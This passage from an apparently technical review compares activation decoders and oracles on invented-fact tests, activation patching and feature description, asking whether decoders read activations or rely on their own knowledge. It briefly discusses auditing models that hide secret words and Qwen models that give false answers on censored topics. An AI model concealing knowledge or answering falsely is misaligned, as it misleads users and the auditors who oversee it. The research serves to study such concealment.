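The decoder would also have to produce "Zephyrball", a word that was not in its training data. Even if the activation had a direction for this sport, only the fine-tuned subject would have the weights that turn that direction into the right letters. The shuffled version is a fairer test because the decoder can already produce words like "skiing".

### Teaching the decoder the same facts

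Millicent Li et al. next tested whether a decoder reads the invented facts better after learning about the invented world. They made a larger version of that world with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The subject learned about all 200 people, while the decoder learned about 160 and then had the usual LIT training. They tested the decoder on the other 40 people, whose facts only the subject had learned.

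A second run used the same decoder, but the subject was an ordinary Llama that had learned nothing about the invented world. If the decoder's answers depended on the subject's knowledge, its score should have fallen.

| Attribute | LIT, both models learned the data | LIT, only the decoder learned it | Linear probe, first subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
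| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The score didn't fall. Patchscopes shows the same pattern, with averages of 0.35 and 0.37.

Some of the rise from zero to 0.24 could come from guessing. The decoder had learned which answers were possible, though not the facts about the 40 test people, and this is enough to make some guesses right. With ten equally common answers, a random guess is right 10 per cent of the time. The rate is higher if there are fewer answers or some are more common than others, and a reply that names two possible answers has two chances. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that a decoder must share the subject's knowledge to read it, although Millicent Li et al. lean towards that view and write that decoders may have to train on the same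 data as the models they inspect.

The paper doesn't give a score for always guessing the most common answer, but the second run provides a rough substitute. That subject knew nothing about these people, so every correct answer came from guessing or from the decoder's own knowledge. The 0.24 from the first run is no higher than this baseline. With 40 people, the standard error for one attribute is about

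√(0.24 × 0.76 / 40) ≈ 0.07

so the test could have missed a small effect.

Millicent Li et al. also don't specify whether the second run used the same 40 people. If it did, neither model knew the facts, and 0.27 is the score for guessing. If it used people from the decoder's training data, the decoder could have recalled some of the answers. Then 0.27 would overestimate the score for guessing, and the decoder might have read a little information from the activations in the first run.

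The probe's average of 0.25 is no better than this baseline either, even though the researchers trained it directly on the activations to predict these answers. Perhaps the subject's middle layer doesn't represent the facts at this point, or perhaps 160 examples are too few for the probe to find them among 4,096 dimensions. Either way, the decoder's failure isn't good evidence that it missed information it could have extracted.

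### Why activation oracles recovered more

Karvonen and colleagues got a more positive result. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own dataset of 100 people, using only the shuffled version. They fine-tuned the subject models on 50,000 biographies and interviews. The oracles came from the original models and were not trained on any of these texts.

For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with an untrained decoder to about 14 per cent with an oracle trained on the full mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles couldn't have recalled the answers, and the shuffling removed any help from stereotypes. With 600 questions, a 14 per cent score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

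Guessing could still account for part of the rise. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving one of them every time would be right 3 to 5 per cent of the time. Guessing a popular sport could be right more often, and a trained oracle may be better than an untrained decoder at naming a plausible one. The best control would be to apply the same oracle to the original model, which never learned the facts, as Millicent Li et al. did in their second run. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare the oracle with less trained decoders.

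The contrast between zero and 14 per cent exaggerates the disagreement between the two papers, because the zero comes from invented words. On shuffled facts, the LIT decoder averaged about 4 per cent and the open-model oracles about 14 per cent. Several differences could explain this smaller gap:

- **Decoder training.** The oracles had about 60 times as many examples, of more varied kinds. For Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained on the LatentQA data alone did poorly on this test, and adding the other tasks produced large gains.
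- **Subject training.** Karvonen and colleagues put "Name:" and the person's name in the user's message and a biography in the reply. The subject therefore learned to start on the facts as soon as it had read the name, which may have made them easier to find in its activations. Millicent Li et al. trained their subjects on the texts alone.
- **Scoring.** Karvonen and colleagues accepted alternative names for about ten answers, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey".

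More varied training is the best supported of these, but it doesn't explain Claude's higher score, because all the Claude oracles scored about the same, including those trained on less varied data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have stored the facts differently, or that differences in its oracles' training mattered. For instance, the Claude oracles were fully fine-tuned instead of trained with LoRA.

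The subjects themselves answered more than 80 per cent of open questions correctly, but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the subjects they were reading. Karvonen and colleagues think the oracles may have access to information that the subjects cannot easily use in this format.

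They also mention the 25 per cent that a linear probe reached in the earlier paper as context for their low scores. That probe chose from at most ten answers, and a decoder reading an uninformed subject did equally well. The 25 per cent is therefore not an upper limit for a test with many more possible answers.

Despite the missing control, these results make it unlikely that a decoder is limited to facts it learned in its own training. Results from the Taboo models also support this, since oracles and autoencoders built from the original models identified secret words that only the fine-tuned subjects had learned to hide. In both cases, the decoder's activation space was nearly the same as the subject's, and the decoder already had a word for the answer. No published study appears to have tested the opposite combination, in which a decoder from another model family is trained on the subject's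 new facts before it reads the subject's activations.

### When the decoder already knows the answer

Shared knowledge can also make a decoder look accurate when it isn't reading the activations. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have learned about events that the Chinese government censors, but often give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could extract this knowledge. They gave the subject questions about the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang, and asked the oracle what the subject was concealing.

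The oracle always distinguished these questions from harmless ones, but it could do that just by recognising the topic. An ordinary Qwen that read the conversation as text did about as well as the oracle on most of the questions and gave more detail on two of the three topics. When the oracle was run without any activations, its answers were as good or better, and it sometimes revealed more about Falun Gong and Tiananmen.

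The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it had learned about the same events. Its training on questions about hidden instructions and model behaviour seems to have weakened its habit of censoring information about them. The oracle's statements about the subject's knowledge were true because both models had the same pretraining, but an auditor who only checked whether they were true would have wrongly concluded that the oracle had read them from the activations. Three questions are enough to show this problem, though too few to estimate accuracy.

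This kind of success would disappear if the subject model's knowledge changed. The LIT decoder went on describing Mohammad Aziz as a Pakistani cricket fan after the subject model had learned that he was a French skier, as a decoder relying on its own knowledge would. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* concludes that the oracle's own knowledge dominated on the censored topics, and recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

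The decoder's knowledge may also affect how easily a question misleads it. Millicent Li et al. added wrong suggestions to their questions about real facts, such as "I think the official currency is" followed by the wrong currency. This lowered the LIT decoder's accuracy much more than rewording the question did. In the examples they examined, the decoder was more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about the United States than one about Ukraine. If this holds generally, the decoder checks suggestions partly against its own knowledge, and does so less well for less familiar subjects.

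### Predicting the effect of changing an activation

Belinda Li et al. included a run without activations in one of their experiments. The task was to predict the result of activation patching, in which researchers replace one of a model's activations and observe how the output changes.

Suppose the subject reads "Paris is the capital of" and is told to choose among France, Spain, Italy and a few other answers. The researchers run the same prompt again, but at one token, in a block of about a quarter of the layers, they replace the activations with those from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The subject might now answer "Italy" or still answer "France".

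The decoder receives the Paris sentence, the token, the layers and a single vector, the average of the substituted activations over the block. It doesn't receive the Rome sentence. It has to predict whether the output changes and what the output will be, and both must be right to count as an exact match.

Belinda Li et al. trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to make these predictions about themselves and about each other. They also trained each model to make predictions about itself without the vector. The middle column gives F1 scores, which measure how well the decoder separates outputs that change from those that don't. All scores are out of 100.

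| Subject | Decoder | Receives the vector? | Exact match | Whether the output changes | Content of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | Yes | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen | Qwen | No | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen | Llama | Yes | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama | Llama | Yes | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama | Llama | No | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama | Qwen | Yes | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |

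Training was essential, since untrained Qwen and Llama scored only 5.0 and 3.2 on exact match when predicting their own behaviour. After training, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. But Qwen predicted its own behaviour better without the vector than Llama predicted Qwen's with it. When Llama was the subject, it also scored higher on exact match without the vector than Qwen did with it.

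These scores put a limit on how much of the lead can come from reading the vector. Let S be the same-model decoder's score with the vector and S₀ its score without it, and let D and D₀ be the corresponding scores for the different model. The lead then has two parts:

S − D = (S₀ − D₀) + [(S − S₀) − (D − D₀)]

The first part is the lead that would exist without the vector. The second is how much more the same-model decoder gains from the vector than the other decoder does. Belinda Li et al. don't report D₀, but having the vector presumably doesn't make the other decoder worse, so D₀ is at most D. For Qwen as the subject, the first part is therefore at least

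59.9 − 54.1 = 5.8 points

out of a total lead of 9.9. Reading the vector better can account for at most the other 4.1 points. With Llama as the subject, at least 3.5 of the 6.9 points don't depend on the vector. The one exception is in predicting whether Llama's output changes, where Qwen with the vector did slightly better than Llama without it.

A decoder can do fairly well without the vector partly because the outcomes follow regular patterns, which either decoder could learn. Belinda Li et al. balanced the data overall, but the token and layers still carry a lot of information about the outcome. In the training data for Llama, replacing the activation for the original answer's token changed the output in 96 per cent of examples when the patch was in the second quarter of the layers, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the last quarter.

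The copy's further advantage probably comes from its tendency to respond to the sentence as the subject would. When the patch has no effect, the right prediction is the subject's original answer, even if that answer is factually wrong. A copy of Qwen can usually predict this answer by giving its own, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from Llama's.

Removing the layer number or the token from the input made little difference to the Qwen decoder, which scored 65.0 without the layer number and 63.9 without the token. Both runs still included the vector, and a decoder can work out the layer number and the token from the vector and the sentence. When Belinda Li et al. trained Llama to do this, it was right 98.7 per cent of the time.

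### A task with no activation at all

In another task, called input ablation, neither decoder receives an activation. The subject answers a multiple-choice exam question from MMLU with a hint, such as "The answer is B", added at the end. The decoder reads the same question and hint as text, then predicts whether the subject's answer would change without the hint and what the answer would be.

| Subject | Same-model decoder, exact match | Different decoder, exact match | Lead |
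|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama) | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen) | 7.1 |

No vector is inserted here, so this lead can't come from reading one better. The right prediction is the answer the subject gives without the hint, which a copy can produce by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. If Qwen wrongly answers C, its copy will probably answer C too. Llama may answer the question correctly and still mispredict Qwen's answer.

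Qwen may be the stronger decoder, or its answers may be easier to predict. Averaging over both subjects removes these differences, because each model then appears once as a subject and once as a decoder in both the same-model and different-model averages. The same-model average is 73.6 and the different-model average is 57.4, a lead of about 16 points. The same calculation for activation patching gives a lead of about eight points, so the same-model advantage was about twice as large in the task without an inserted vector. The tasks differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that inserting a vector reduces the advantage.

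Belinda Li et al. treat the results on both tasks as evidence of privileged access, and in a broad sense they may be. As a copy reads the question, it produces activations much like the subject's, and fine-tuning can teach it to use them. But the copy has this access because it carries out nearly the same computation as the subject, which gives an auditor no reason to expect the copy to be better at reading a vector taken from another run.

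The task also doesn't show whether the copy benefits from knowing the same facts, making the same mistakes or responding to hints in the same way. The advantage doesn't appear in every text-only task. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage.

### Why describing features is different

A decoder that describes SAE features receives a prompt containing the vector, the layer number and a request such as "Generate a description of this feature". A feature has no input text, so the decoder can't find the answer by behaving as the subject would. The only other information in the prompt is the layer number, which has little effect on the descriptions. Any difference in accuracy between decoders must therefore involve how they use the vector.

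Knowledge can still matter here, since a decoder can't name a concept it hasn't learned. But most of the labels describe ordinary things such as city names, which Qwen has learned as well as Llama has. A separate language model generated the labels, so a copy of the subject doesn't score higher for sharing the subject's mistakes. Better starting projections also made Llama-3.1-70B more accurate without changing its knowledge.

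Reading full activations falls between the two kinds of task, because a decoder can recover part of the text behind them. A copy of the subject model can then process that text much as the subject did, so Qwen's much larger loss on full activations could be due partly to knowledge and not only to coordinates.

The most direct way to separate the effects of shared representations and shared knowledge would be to use a rotated copy of the subject, like the one Elhage and colleagues built. A rotated copy of Llama, trained to describe the original Llama's activations, would start with the same knowledge and computations as the original, but in different coordinates. Any accuracy it lost compared with an unrotated copy would come from the coordinates alone. No published study appears to have tried this.
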